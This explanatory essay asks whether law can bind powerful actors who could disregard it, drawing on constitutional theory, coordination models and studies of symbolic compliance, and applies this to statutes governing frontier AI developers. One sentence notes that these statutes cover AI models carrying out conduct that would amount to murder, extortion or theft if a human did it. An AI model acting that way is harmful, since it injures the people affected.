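# Can law bind powerful actors who choose to disregard it, and what follows for governing AI developers?

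## What does it mean for law to bind a powerful actor?

The rule of law is the condition in which everyone, including those who govern, is subject to public, general and stable rules that independent courts apply. Political thinkers have held it up as an ideal since Aristotle. Its weak point is that a statute or judgment changes what a government or a very large company does only if other people act on it, such as officials who carry out the order, banks that freeze the account, and voters or trading partners who penalize the breach. Whether those people will act when the rule-breaker is powerful is an old question about kings and presidents, and it now also applies to the companies that build advanced AI, because several legislatures have passed statutes addressed to them.

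### The rule of law and rule by law

In *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (first published in 1885), the English lawyer A. V. Dicey used "the rule of law" to mean three things. First, no one can be punished except for a breach of law established in the ordinary courts. Second, everyone, whatever their rank, answers to the same law in the same courts. Third, the rights of individuals rest on what judges have decided in actual cases. On this view, a prime minister who acts without legal authority is as liable as a constable or a tax collector.

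Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher writing in the 1960s, focused on what rules must be like for people to live by them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), he held that rules should be general, public, prospective (made before the conduct they judge), coherent, clear, stable and possible to follow, and that officials should act in line with the rules as declared. A government that ignores its own law fails the last requirement. Joseph Raz, writing in 1977, compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife. Sharpness makes a knife good at cutting, whatever it is used for, and a legal system can likewise fully satisfy the rule of law and still serve wicked ends.

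Under rule by law, rulers use statutes, courts and police to control other people but are not bound by the law themselves. Writers usually apply the term to authoritarian states. Even these rulers have to issue orders that are fairly general, public and stable, which gives their subjects some predictability, so some theorists prefer to describe a continuum between rule by law and rule of law. The two ends differ in who must obey, and under rule by law the obligations fall almost entirely on the ruled. A country can therefore have busy courts, enforceable contracts and convicted tax cheats while its leaders answer to nobody, which makes the quality of everyday justice poor evidence of whether the law binds those leaders.

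A rule can also be valid without having any effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that an individual rule is valid when a higher rule authorised its making, even if nobody follows it. So a judgment that a president ignores is still law, and lawyers who call the president's conduct illegal are right, but they have not shown what will happen next. Kelsen added that a rule is valid only if people by and large follow the legal order as a whole. After a successful revolution, therefore, the old constitution is no longer valid law, even if it was properly enacted.

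Dicey thought that foreign constitution-makers had focused on defining rights and given too little attention to remedies. The French constitution of 1791 proclaimed liberty of conscience, a free press and the responsibility of officials, but he doubted that those rights had ever been less secure than at the height of the Revolution. He rated the English Habeas Corpus Acts "worth a hundred constitutional articles guaranteeing individual liberty." The Acts declare no principle, but they let a prisoner demand that a judge examine the grounds of detention.

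### What would the actor have done anyway?

Law constrains an actor when the actor behaves differently than it otherwise would have, either because of the law itself or because of how others would respond to a breach. This definition is hard to apply because we can't observe what the same government would have done at the same moment without the law.

Compliance with a law doesn't show that the law changed anyone's conduct, though it is much easier to see. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2014) defines compliance as a match between conduct and a legal standard, and calls a law effective if the conduct would have been different without it. Russia's position under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set national limits on emissions, shows how much the two can differ. The treaty's negotiators measured cuts from 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia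 had already made huge reductions when it ratified, for reasons unrelated to its legal commitments. In talks on acid rain, the United States similarly argued for a standard based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed at home. Actors who help write a rule can ask for one they already satisfy, and then comply with it without changing what they do.

The same gap between acting consistently with the law and obeying it exists inside a country. In *Is legality political?*, the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer observes that he would be unwilling to eat human flesh even if the laws against cannibalism were repealed. He also compares two cases concerning race in American public life. California's voters passed Proposition 209, which prohibited certain racial preferences in public employment, education and contracting, and in doing so they happened to agree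 with what the Supreme Court had already held. The University of Michigan changed its admissions system because the Court had ruled against it. Both outcomes were consistent with the Court's decisions, but only Michigan's came from obeying one.

Schauer (2010), in *When and How (If at All) Does Law Constrain Official Action?*, also hypothesizes that officials rarely obey a law just because it is the law, and that voters rarely punish them for illegal acts whose results the voters like. He offered this hypothesis to provoke research, and he had in mind law with no sanction behind it. A minister who backs down for fear of losing office has not obeyed the law in Schauer's strict sense, but is still under legal constraint as defined above if the threat to office arose from the breach.

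Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, would object to calling this law. In their view, which Bradley and Morrison (2013) report in an essay on presidential power, whatever holds a modern president back is "politics and public opinion". Part of the disagreement is about whether the public's reaction can count as a legal constraint. If voters would have been just as angry had the act been lawful, the constraint was entirely political, but if they were angry because a court had found the act unlawful, the law contributed to the constraint through politics. Because the second case is a real possibility, showing that the pressure was political is not enough to rule out legal constraint.

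So obedience alone proves little. A breach doesn't prove that law is powerless either, though people constantly infer that it does. A driver who does 75 where the limit is 65, but would have done 95 without a limit, is breaking the law and still slowing down because of it. Schauer makes a similar point about officials, who can give weight to a legal reason and still decide that other reasons outweigh it. Meyer applies the point to treaties, arguing that a state may fall short of a human rights convention every year and still treat people better than it would have without one. He borrows the term "Perfect Compliance Fallacy" for the mistake of treating individual violations as proof that international law in general does not work.

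Breaches are still worth examining. Putnam (2019) argues that scholars of international law over-corrected when they discarded compliance as a measure, and made it harder to see how law affects behaviour. That seems right, since a breach is at least visible. It is sensible to interpret a breach in light of what the actor wanted, and to give most weight to cases where the law changed but the actor's interests did not (Michigan is one), or where an actor gave up something it clearly wanted to keep.

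### Ways of disregarding a law

An actor that would rather not follow a rule has more choices than breaking it in public.

- Open defiance. President Andrew Jackson, in a story that Dicey repeats without vouching for it, remarked of a judgment by Chief Justice John Marshall, "let him now enforce it, if he can"; nobody ever did.
- Delay. Ten years after the Supreme Court held school segregation unconstitutional in 1954, only about one black child in a hundred in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.
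- Feigned compliance. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted.
- Keeping to the letter only, or creative compliance. Under a court order to let app makers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links and charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through them.
- Paying the penalty and carrying on. Delivery companies in New York pay for parking tickets in bulk and go on double-parking.
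- Having the law changed. After the Supreme Court ruled against the military commissions that President George W. Bush had set up for terrorism suspects, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), Congress authorised commissions by statute within months.
- Securing a promise of non-enforcement. Apple and Google put TikTok back in their American app stores in February 2025, despite a statute forbidding it, after the attorney general assured them that they would face no liability.

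Bradley and Morrison note that presidents very rarely concede that they are acting against the law. Presidents instead argue that the law does not require what their critics think it does, as the Obama administration did over its military operations in Libya in 2011. Their arguments sometimes have merit, and Bradley and Morrison do not call conduct non-compliant when the dispute about the law is genuine and reasonable. That standard is fair, but it also gives any actor with good lawyers a reason to manufacture a dispute.

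Having the law changed is the hardest of these techniques to classify, because it is often proper. The Bush administration could not carry on after *Hamdan* without votes in Congress, and that was itself a constraint. The strength of this constraint depends on how easily the actor can get the statute it wants. People in different political camps use these techniques. Schauer compares the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance with the decisions of mayors in San Francisco and New Paltz, New York, to marry same-sex couples against the state law of the time, and finds much the same attitude to inconvenient law in both.

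### Who is hard to bind, and why

Governments are hard to bind because they control how the law is enforced. Dicey saw that the Supreme Court's judgments against an American state have no force if the president withholds the means of executing them. The same difficulty applies more directly to a judgment against the president. Governments also choose judges, and Dicey thought the temptation to choose agreeable ones "irresistible". Often courts give no judgment at all. American courts have generally refused to decide whether a president may start hostilities without Congress. Members of Congress who sued over Yugoslavia and over Libya both lost because they lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a personal legal injury. And since lawyers treat past practice as evidence of what the constitution permits, a president whom Congress fails to resist may gain lawful power.

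States have no government above them, and they write the rules they are supposed to follow. They can refuse to sign a treaty, or sign one that requires little of them. Enforcement falls to other states. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) lists the substitutes that scholars have proposed for a world police force: retaliation in kind, damage to a state's reputation, and "outcasting", which means shutting the offender out of the benefits of cooperation. All of these are weaker against a state that others need as a partner.

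A very large company has no army or courts and is formally subject to the law like any other company, but it can pay fines that would ruin a smaller firm, keep a case going for years, move operations abroad, and lobby for the rules it prefers. It usually knows far more about its products than the regulator does, and the government may be one of its customers. People already feared the influence of big companies on the law in the nineteenth century. Dicey recalled a charge that James G. Blaine, the Republican candidate for president in 1884, was allied with the railways and would pack the Supreme Court with judges friendly to big business. Dicey accepted that the charge might be baseless, but thought it significant that anyone had made it.

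The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Statutes identify them by thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 at the start of the same year. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo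 and colleagues, 2026) points out that the risks covered in California and New York include conduct by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

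## Why would an actor who could break the law obey it?

Philosophers doubted that law could bind a ruler long before any company was large enough to raise the same doubt. In 1576 the French jurist Jean Bodin defined sovereignty as an "absolute and perpetual power", which seems to leave no room for legal limits, although Goldsmith and Levinson point out in *Law for States* (2009) that he also envisaged constitutional and international limits on the state. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign who makes the laws can repeal any that become a nuisance, so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." In the nineteenth century the English legal theorist John Austin defined law as a sovereign's command backed by force. Because nobody commands the sovereign, he classed constitutional law as "positive morality" and denied that it was law properly so called.

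Hobbes's argument would be decisive for a ruler who needed nobody's help, but actual rulers need soldiers, tax collectors, clerks and lenders. Even a president who has settled on a policy depends on officials to carry it out, and Dragu and Polborn (2013) model that dependence as a possible reason for governments to stay within legal limits. So we also need to explain why everyone else would insist on the law when going along with the breach is usually easier.

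### The popular president

Suppose a president believes that a measure is vital to win a war or stop a financial collapse, and most of the country agrees, but the constitution forbids it. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why the president would not override the rule or reinterpret it to permit the measure. Presidents have sometimes done so in emergencies, and Levinson seeks to explain why they haven't done so routinely when a limit was inconvenient.

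When the American constitution was new, James Madison expected written rights to become "parchment barriers", because real power lay with the majority. If a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, he wrote, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, which Dicey later rated above a hundred declarations of rights. Madison hoped instead that the structure of government would protect the constitution by giving power to people with an interest in keeping it. Levinson objects that Madison never explained why a majority willing to violate a right would leave that structure alone.

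Lawyers usually answer that courts will enforce the limits, but that doesn't explain why a president with an army would listen to judges. Presidents have sometimes refused to. After the Federalist party lost the election of 1800, it tried to hold on to power through the judiciary. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans, who now controlled Congress and the presidency, repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into submission.

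Levinson collects several mechanisms from the social sciences that might lead powerful people to accept a rule that hurts them. The simplest is coordination. Drivers care much more that everyone uses the same side of the road than which side it is, and rival political groups can be in a similar position. A party that loses an election may prefer to govern, but it prefers losing to civil war. An existing arrangement is more secure when it would be harder to agree on a new one.

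Reciprocity works over a longer period. A party in power may leave the courts independent because it expects to lose power one day and will want their protection then. According to Levinson, this works only when the long-run gains from cooperation are large, the participants care about the future, the terms are clear, and the relationship has no known end. Reputation works the same way with third parties, who will deal more readily with an actor that has kept its word to others.

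Arrangements also gain supporters over time. Political parties organize themselves around federalism or a voting system, and advocacy groups spend decades learning to litigate, so both would lose a great deal if the system changed. Some rules create their own supporters, as the tax deduction for mortgage interest did by producing a large class of homeowners determined to keep it. Similarly, people who gain the right to vote do not vote to give it up. Finally, people who have always lived under an arrangement may, out of habit, stop seeing it as a choice.

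Levinson recognises that the same forces protect Social Security as well as constitutions. But he offers a reason why institutions might outlast particular policies, and it bears directly on the popular president. An institution produces a long stream of decisions that nobody can fully predict. Two hostile camps in a university faculty might never agree on any single appointment, yet both may defer to an appointments committee, because each expects to win some of the time and the alternative is endless fighting. In the same way, a president's supporters may accept a court that blocks one measure they want, because they expect it to protect them when the other side is in office. The argument is weaker for people who expect always to win or always to lose.

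In *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, a reply to Levinson, Josh Chafetz argues that this account leaves out political morality, which he sees as the source of at least some constitutional commitment. He draws on an Aristotelian view, influential among the framers of the American constitution, that people feel obliged to follow what the community has determined to be the public good. A president who feels this obligation complies without weighing the costs and benefits.

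Some evidence supports the idea that people obey the law out of a sense of duty. Hadfield and Weingast survey experiments in which people pay to punish bad behaviour, and research showing that people comply more readily with rules that they think treat them fairly. But they also object that assuming a taste for lawfulness doesn't explain where the taste comes from. These findings may not apply to presidents, who are an unusual population, and Schauer hypothesises that officials rarely obey a law just because it is the law. Conscience can also favour breaking the law. Levinson's president sincerely believes that the forbidden measure will save the country, and may feel morally obliged to take it. Chafetz is probably right that duty explains some obedience, but it would be risky to design a rule that works only if the person it restrains has a sense of duty.

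### Law without a police force above it

People often dismiss international law because it has no legislature, final court or police force. Goldsmith and Levinson argue that constitutional law has the same defects. A constitution has no ordinary legislature to keep it up to date, its meaning stays in dispute for generations, and no authority above the government can force it to accept an unpopular decision. They quote the political theorist Stephen Holmes, who asks, "why do people with guns obey people without guns?" Anyone who calls international law a sham for these reasons should be equally doubtful about the constitution. But if constitutions do restrain governments, then law can work without an enforcer above the government.

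They therefore divide law differently. International and constitutional law, which they group together as public law, govern the state itself and can't fully rely on the state for enforcement. Ordinary domestic law governs private people and companies, and the state enforces it. An AI developer falls into this second, easier category because the state can use courts, fines and police against it. But whether the state will use them against a company it needs or fears again depends on the state's own conduct, and no higher police force can make it act.

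Hathaway and Shapiro argue in *Outcasting* (2011) that a legal system can rely on outsiders to enforce its rules, and that outsiders can do this without physical force by outcasting the offender, which means excluding it from the benefits of cooperation. They think lawyers have looked for the wrong kind of enforcement because they take the modern state as their only model of law. On that model, the legal system must enforce its own rules, ultimately by physical force, as when a driver who ignores a ticket for blocking a fire hydrant may have the car towed. In a summary for the law blog Opinio Juris, also titled *Outcasting* (2011), they stress that outcasting is much more than shaming or shunning.

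Law can be enforced without police by excluding those who break it. Medieval Iceland had law but no police, and the medieval church could excommunicate people under canon law. The World Trade Organization has no officers to send to a member that breaks the trade rules, but it can authorise the injured member to withdraw trade benefits in return. A government that expects its exporters to suffer has a reason to comply. The Universal Postal Union and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, also rely on exclusion.

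Hathaway and Shapiro connect the design of these regimes to the problems with outcasting. Excluding someone also hurts those who do it, so some regimes make it mandatory. If the victim's own refusal to cooperate would not hurt the violator enough, a regime can bring in third parties. They also accept that outcasting works only where there are benefits to withhold, favours the powerful over the weak, and can't physically stop anyone because it is nonviolent. The advantage it gives the powerful matters most here, and it applies to companies as well as states. A small customer that boycotts a supplier it cannot replace mainly hurts itself. Many small parties can make exclusion hurt if they manage to act together.

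### A ruler and two groups

Barry Weingast, an American political scientist, built a theory of limited government around that difficulty. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect limits when the prospect of citizens reacting together to a breach makes it in their interest to do so. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) starts from a society of one sovereign and two citizens. The numbers below illustrate this kind of argument and come from neither paper.

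Two groups, A and B, each have 8 units of something they value. A ruler is considering a breach of the law that would take 3 units from each. Each group must decide whether to resist without knowing what the other will do. A group that resists loses 1 unit by doing so, and resistance stops the ruler only if both groups resist.

| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 4, B has 5 |
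| **A gives in** | A has 5, B has 4 | A has 5, B has 5 |

Each group loses 1 if both resist and 3 if neither does. A group that resists alone loses both amounts, 4 in total, which is the worst result in the table.

Two outcomes are stable, both groups resisting and both giving in, because neither group could do better by changing its choice alone. A group that stopped resisting while the other continued would drop from 7 to 5, and a group that resisted alone would drop from 5 to 4. Everyone except the ruler prefers the outcome where both resist, but that isn't enough to bring it about. With these numbers, a group does better by resisting only if it thinks the chance that the other will resist is above one in three.

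A ruler who expects both groups to resist will leave them alone. The limit is then a self-enforcing rule, which everyone keeps because of what they expect of one another. A ruler who expects both to give in takes the 6. The two cases have the same written law, resources and preferences, and differ only in expectations. This also makes legal constraint hard to see from outside, because nobody has to resist where it works best.

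Few rulers rob everyone at once. Suppose the ruler takes 3 from A and leaves B untouched, while each group still loses 1 by resisting and resistance still succeeds only if both join. Whatever A does, B now has 7 if it helps and 8 if it stands aside, so it stands aside. A cannot win alone, so it gives in. The good outcome disappears, even though the two groups together would lose only 2 by resisting, compared with 3 by giving in. Weingast emphasized this kind of asymmetry. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he observes that when citizens disagree about their rights, a government can violate the rights of some and keep the support of the others.

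B has a selfish reason to help only if it expects to be next. It might well expect that, since A, once abandoned, is unlikely to turn out for B, and the ruler will know it. Suppose that standing aside today costs B 3 in every later period, while helping today deters the ruler for good. How much those later losses weigh depends on B's discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of one unit received a period from now. A group with δ near 0 cares only about the present, and one with δ near 1 cares about next year almost as much as this year. The future losses are worth

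3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + … = 3δ / (1 − δ).

B helps when this is at least 1, the amount it saves by standing aside. That happens when δ is at least 1/4.

The low threshold of one quarter depends heavily on B's certainty that its turn will come. If B sees only a one-in-ten chance that standing aside will bring those losses, its expected future loss falls to a tenth and the required δ rises to about 0.77. The ruler can also pay B to stand aside. If B is certain to be next but receives 1 of the 3 taken from A, it gets 9 today by standing aside and 7 by helping, so it helps only if δ is at least 2/5. If B believes that the ruler will never touch it, it has no selfish reason to help, however patient it is.

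Chafetz's point also applies here. If the members of B feel that letting the ruler rob A would be wrong, and that feeling outweighs the 1 they would save, they will help even if they ignore the future, provided they expect A to resist. A fairly weak sense of duty, spread across many people who each have little to lose, could therefore matter more than a strong one in the ruler.

One of the cases to which Weingast applies the theory is England in the 1680s, which followed roughly this course. The Crown moved against the Whigs, one of the two main political groupings, while the other, the Tories, supported the Crown. Then James II alienated the Tories too, and in 1688 leading men from both sides invited William of Orange to intervene. The settlement that followed included a public list of things a king must not do, so a Whig and a Tory who agreed on little else could both recognise a breach.

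The ruler may want the limit as well, for a reason that turns Hobbes's argument against him. A sovereign who can escape any promise will have trouble finding anyone who believes one. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, applies this to a leader's own supporters, who risk a great deal for rewards that the leader will later be tempted to withhold. A leader whom those supporters could jointly bring down can make them a credible promise and so attract more of them. In an article featured in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, Douglass North and Weingast make a related economic argument that a rule has quite different effects when the sovereign can readily revise it than when the sovereign can't. In their account, rulers seldom kept such commitments of their own accord, but after 1688 others could hold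 the Crown to them. A ruler looking for lenders or allies therefore has a reason to accept limits, but much less reason to keep them once the money has arrived.

### What a court can do without force

The two groups in the illustration can both recognize a breach. Real people disagree, often in good faith, about what counts as one, and they may fail to act together because one of them thinks nothing wrong has happened. Hadfield and Weingast build their theory on this problem. In their model, a seller deals with two buyers over many periods. The seller can benefit from various actions that harm a buyer, and each buyer has a private view of which ones count as cheating. Losing one buyer's trade for a period isn't enough to deter the seller, but losing both buyers' trade is. Hadfield and Weingast note that the model could equally describe citizens and a sovereign.

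The buyers can't consult each other, so they need a public standard for what counts as a breach. It won't match either buyer's own view exactly, so each will sometimes have to give up a period's trade over something done to the other buyer, or over conduct she considers harmless. A buyer accepts this if the standard agrees with her view often enough that following it is better for her than having no deterrence. If either buyer decides that following it isn't worthwhile, the boycott collapses and nothing deters the seller.

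Hadfield and Weingast derive from this a list of qualities that the public standard needs. The list closely resembles Fuller's, although they are asking what rules must be like for scattered people to enforce them. A buyer deciding whether to boycott has to find out what the standard requires, so it must be public. She has to be confident that the other buyer reads it the same way, so it must be clear, with some recognised authority to settle doubtful cases. She bears a loss now to deter wrongs later, so it must be stable. Nobody can list every future wrong, so it must be general enough for her to apply it to new cases. And she may be the only one who knows what happened to her, so the process must let her present those facts.

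This account explains how a court can matter without any force of its own. When a court publicly rules that someone has broken the law, people learn what happened and know that everyone else has heard it too. In medieval Iceland, an official called the Law Speaker settled what the law was, though he commanded nobody. This account also leads Hadfield and Weingast to think that rule-of-law programmes in poor countries have often failed because they built courts and police forces and assumed that the shared expectations would follow.

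Richard Nixon's surrender of his tapes fits the theory fairly well. As *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age* recalls, Nixon's lawyer at first equivocated about whether the president would obey a Supreme Court order to hand them over. In July 1974 the Court ruled against Nixon unanimously. He gave up the tapes and resigned the following month. The Court could not have seized the tapes, but after its ruling a refusal would have been unmistakable defiance, at a time when Congress was already considering impeachment. But Nixon was already very unpopular, so the episode shows how a ruling can focus existing opposition. It does not answer Levinson's question about a president whom most people support, and that question is more pressing now that American officials have disobeyed court orders since 2025.

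Hadfield and Weingast say that their standard must serve everyone, with no privileged class, but they add that it needs to protect only those people whose participation is essential to enforcement. Gowder (2016), in *The logic of commitment*, sees this pattern in actual societies. Athens kept its officials within the law because male citizens had the wealth, arms and organisation to insist on it. Even the poorest of these citizens had equal legal rights, but women, slaves and resident foreigners, who were not needed for enforcement, did not get the same protection. The United States before abolition, and to a lesser extent long afterwards, had what Gowder calls "the rule of law for whites only."

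A self-enforcing rule can exist to protect an injustice. In his *American Civil War Project*, Weingast describes how a "balance rule" gave the slave states a veto over national policy. Most northerners did not try to attack slavery because the veto would have blocked them, so the rule kept the peace by protecting slavery. It broke down in 1860–61, after attempts to extend it to new territories failed.

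### When the theories expect law to hold

Taken together, these accounts imply that law will restrain an actor who could break it when five conditions hold.

- People can see the breach. Nobody could react to Volkswagen's software until someone found it.
- The rule is clear enough that people who dislike each other will agree that it was broken.
- Enough people lose by the breach, or expect to lose by the next one. How many is enough depends on whose help the rule-breaker needs.
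- Those people expect others to act with them. Under the Articles of Confederation, the American states' first constitution, federal measures were nearly unenforceable because each state gained by shirking, according to Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010), in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*.
- The future matters to them. Gowder cites the Athenians, who were frightened of conspiracies while at war with Sparta and came to see those as a greater danger than losing their legal system.

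Actors are also more tempted to break the law when they have more to lose by obeying it. An official who faces ruin after losing office will fight much harder to keep it than one who can go home and try again. In *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) therefore say that a lasting constitution has to lower the stakes of politics for both ordinary citizens and elites, and give citizens clear signals to rally around. In *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) defend rules that constrain majorities, which critics have long called undemocratic, because they help keep a constitution stable.

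Polarisation weakens several of the conditions at once. If each camp gets its news from its own side, people no longer draw the same conclusion from a court's ruling, because half the public hears that the judges are partisans. Each camp may also fear the other more than it fears an unlawful act by its own leader. In the illustration, B then believes that the ruler will never turn on it, and perhaps enjoys seeing A robbed. Clear drafting can't fix this, since the two camps may agree about what the rule requires and still disagree about whether they want it enforced.

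Gowder points out that a ruler who gains new resources can break up the coalition that upholds the law by paying off some of its members, which may be one reason oil wealth so often goes with bad government. Power can also shift without such payments. Gowder imagines a king who obeys the law because he depends on his nobles for soldiers. Once the king can centralise military power, the nobles can no longer hold him to the law on their own. They may recruit the middle class to help, and the law may then protect more people than before. If they fail, the likely result is dictatorship.

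Ambiguity is most useful to a ruler who breaks the rule in small steps. In the illustration, each group loses 1 unit by resisting, so a breach that takes only half a unit from each isn't worth resisting, even if both groups are certain to act. Ten such breaches take 5 units from each group, more than the single large breach they would have united to stop. The groups can prevent this only if they treat the first small breach as the start of a series, and for that they need a line they can all see the ruler cross. A rule that requires "reasonable" conduct draws no such line. A manufactured dispute about what the rule means can have the same effect if it lasts until the moment for reacting has passed.

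The theory itself is also hard to test, because the game has two stable outcomes, one in which the ruler obeys the law and one in which he does as he pleases. If the law holds, a theorist can say that people expected one another to resist, and if it fails, that they didn't, but nobody observes those expectations directly. Hadfield and Weingast make a similar criticism of earlier coordination models, which fit a consistent dictatorship as well as they fit the rule of law. Their own requirement that the rules be general is meant to exclude dictatorship, but the qualification about essential people still allows some dictatorships. If a ruler needs only a few military commanders, rules that protect those commanders will satisfy the model.

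Gowder also describes a state whose ruler obeys the law even though nobody enforces it against the ruler. The ruler is farsighted and keeps to published laws because a predictable economy yields more tax revenue. The people who could in principle restrain the ruler get little from the law and would do nothing if the ruler abandoned it. This fragile arrangement may still last for centuries because the ruler never does so.

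History gives the theory limited support. Most democratic constitutions fail. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that those adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years, which is roughly what one would expect if written limits last only under demanding conditions. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that the American constitution was self-enforcing by about 1800 "but for the issue of slavery". Slavery led to a civil war, so this is a very large exception for a theory about why constitutions survive.

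The theory works better for comparing cases. It implies that an actor will obey a rule more reliably when breaches are public rather than secret, when the rule draws a clear line rather than setting a vague standard, and when a breach hurts many influential people at once rather than a few unpopular ones. Evidence could disprove any of these predictions, and someone drafting a law can use them without knowing which of the two outcomes a society is in.

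## When does legal compliance become a performance?

If people react only to breaches they can see, an actor that dislikes a rule can keep the rule's supporters quiet by appearing to comply. A company can publish a policy, appoint an officer to oversee it and obtain a reassuring legal opinion without changing what it does. Some critics think this is so common among the powerful that anyone who analyses their conduct in legal terms takes part in the performance.

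### The argument and three versions of it

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Powerful actors shape the rules that apply to them.
2. They can afford to break the rules they failed to shape.
3. Hardly anyone punishes them enough to matter, so they enjoy impunity.
4. Legal analysis of their conduct therefore changes nothing.
5. It also lends that conduct respectability, because it suggests that law governs it.

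The argument that legal analysis changes nothing because hardly anyone punishes the powerful starts from a real problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. But the argument needs something close to the claim that all regulation is futile or malign, which the same article rejects. If the powerful are still punished occasionally, it doesn't follow that legal analysis changes nothing.

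People who argue this way may mean that law never binds the powerful, that it binds them only where little is at stake, or that legal analysis is useless in a particular case because nobody will act on it. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone could accept the third while rejecting the first two.

Law sometimes binds the powerful. Nixon handed over tapes that led to his resignation, and the Bush administration needed a statute from Congress before it could continue its military commissions. The money that large companies spend on finding ways around rules is less dramatic evidence. Some of that spending may be for show, but companies would not need elaborate workarounds for rules that did not constrain them.

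The claim about stakes is harder to test, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample by saying that if the ruler obeyed, the matter must have been minor. A fair test has to measure the stakes before the outcome is known, for instance by how hard the actor fought. Nixon fought hard over the tapes and lost, so it is too strong to say that rulers obey only when the stakes are low. It is still plausible that they tend to, and research on litigation, employment and accounting explains how this tendency can arise even when the courts are honest.

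### How repeat players choose their cases

Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) divides court users into one-shotters and repeat players. A one-shotter, such as someone injured in a car crash, goes to court once or twice in a lifetime, often with a lot at stake. A repeat player, such as an insurance company, handles many similar cases and can lose any one of them without serious harm. It writes the standard contract, knows the court staff and has specialists on hand. It also cares how a ruling will affect later cases, which a one-shotter has no reason to do.

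To see why that last difference matters, suppose an insurer faces 1,000 similar claims and expects to pay $20,000 on each. One claimant has a strong case and a good lawyer, and a ruling in her favour would add $5,000 to each of the other 999 claims, almost $5 million in all. The insurer can offer her $60,000, three times the usual amount, because that is far less than the ruling would cost. She will probably never sue an insurer again, so the precedent is worth nothing to her and she takes the money. The insurer then lets weaker claims go to judgment. Galanter therefore expects precedents to drift in favour of repeat players, which can happen even if every judge decides every case fairly.

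Galanter offered all this as conjecture. According to some of his figures, the American government appealed to the Supreme Court in only about a tenth of the cases it had lost and could have appealed, while its opponents appealed in nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of its appeals, but appellants in general won about two-thirds, so the figures are stronger evidence that the government was selective than that being selective helped it win. Being in court often also doesn't bring power by itself. Galanter mentions the destitute alcoholic, who is in court constantly but has almost none of these advantages.

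The theory fits the claim about stakes fairly well. The insurer's large stake is in the rule, and it settles cases to keep that rule from being put at risk. Someone who counted settlements would see repeated payouts and might overestimate how much the law constrains the insurer. *A Classic at 25*, a later essay on Galanter's article, objects that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do so well in social life. If so, fairer courts would reduce their advantages less than Galanter's readers might hope.

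### When judges accept paperwork as proof

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what employers did after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work. The law was ambiguous about what employers had to do, so they adopted measures they could point to, such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Many of these measures were symbolic compliance, because the policies had little connection with how managers behaved or the offices had no authority over them.

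Edelman argued that courts then learned from employers what compliance looked like, a theory she called legal endogeneity. Once most large employers had a grievance procedure, lawyers advised clients that having one would protect them and argued the same to judges, who began to infer from the procedure that the employer had not discriminated. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested this in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly relied on the mere existence of such structures. Judges were most likely to do so when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's motive.

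*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a follow-up study of the same opinions, found that employers were much more likely to win outright when the judge relied on a structure without examining whether it worked. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a woman said that her supervisor had harassed her. Under her employer's policy, she was supposed to complain first to that supervisor, and she had no guarantee against retaliation. The judge acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do." In another case, an appeal court held it against a dismissed man that he had not used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless.

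The statistics can't prove that the paperwork changed the rulings. A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention the grievance procedure only to fill out the opinion, and controlling for the court, the year and the type of claim doesn't rule that out. *Leopold* is harder to explain this way, as is the finding that the pattern was strongest among liberal judges. Those judges were otherwise more favourable to plaintiffs, which suggests that sympathy for employers is not the main cause.

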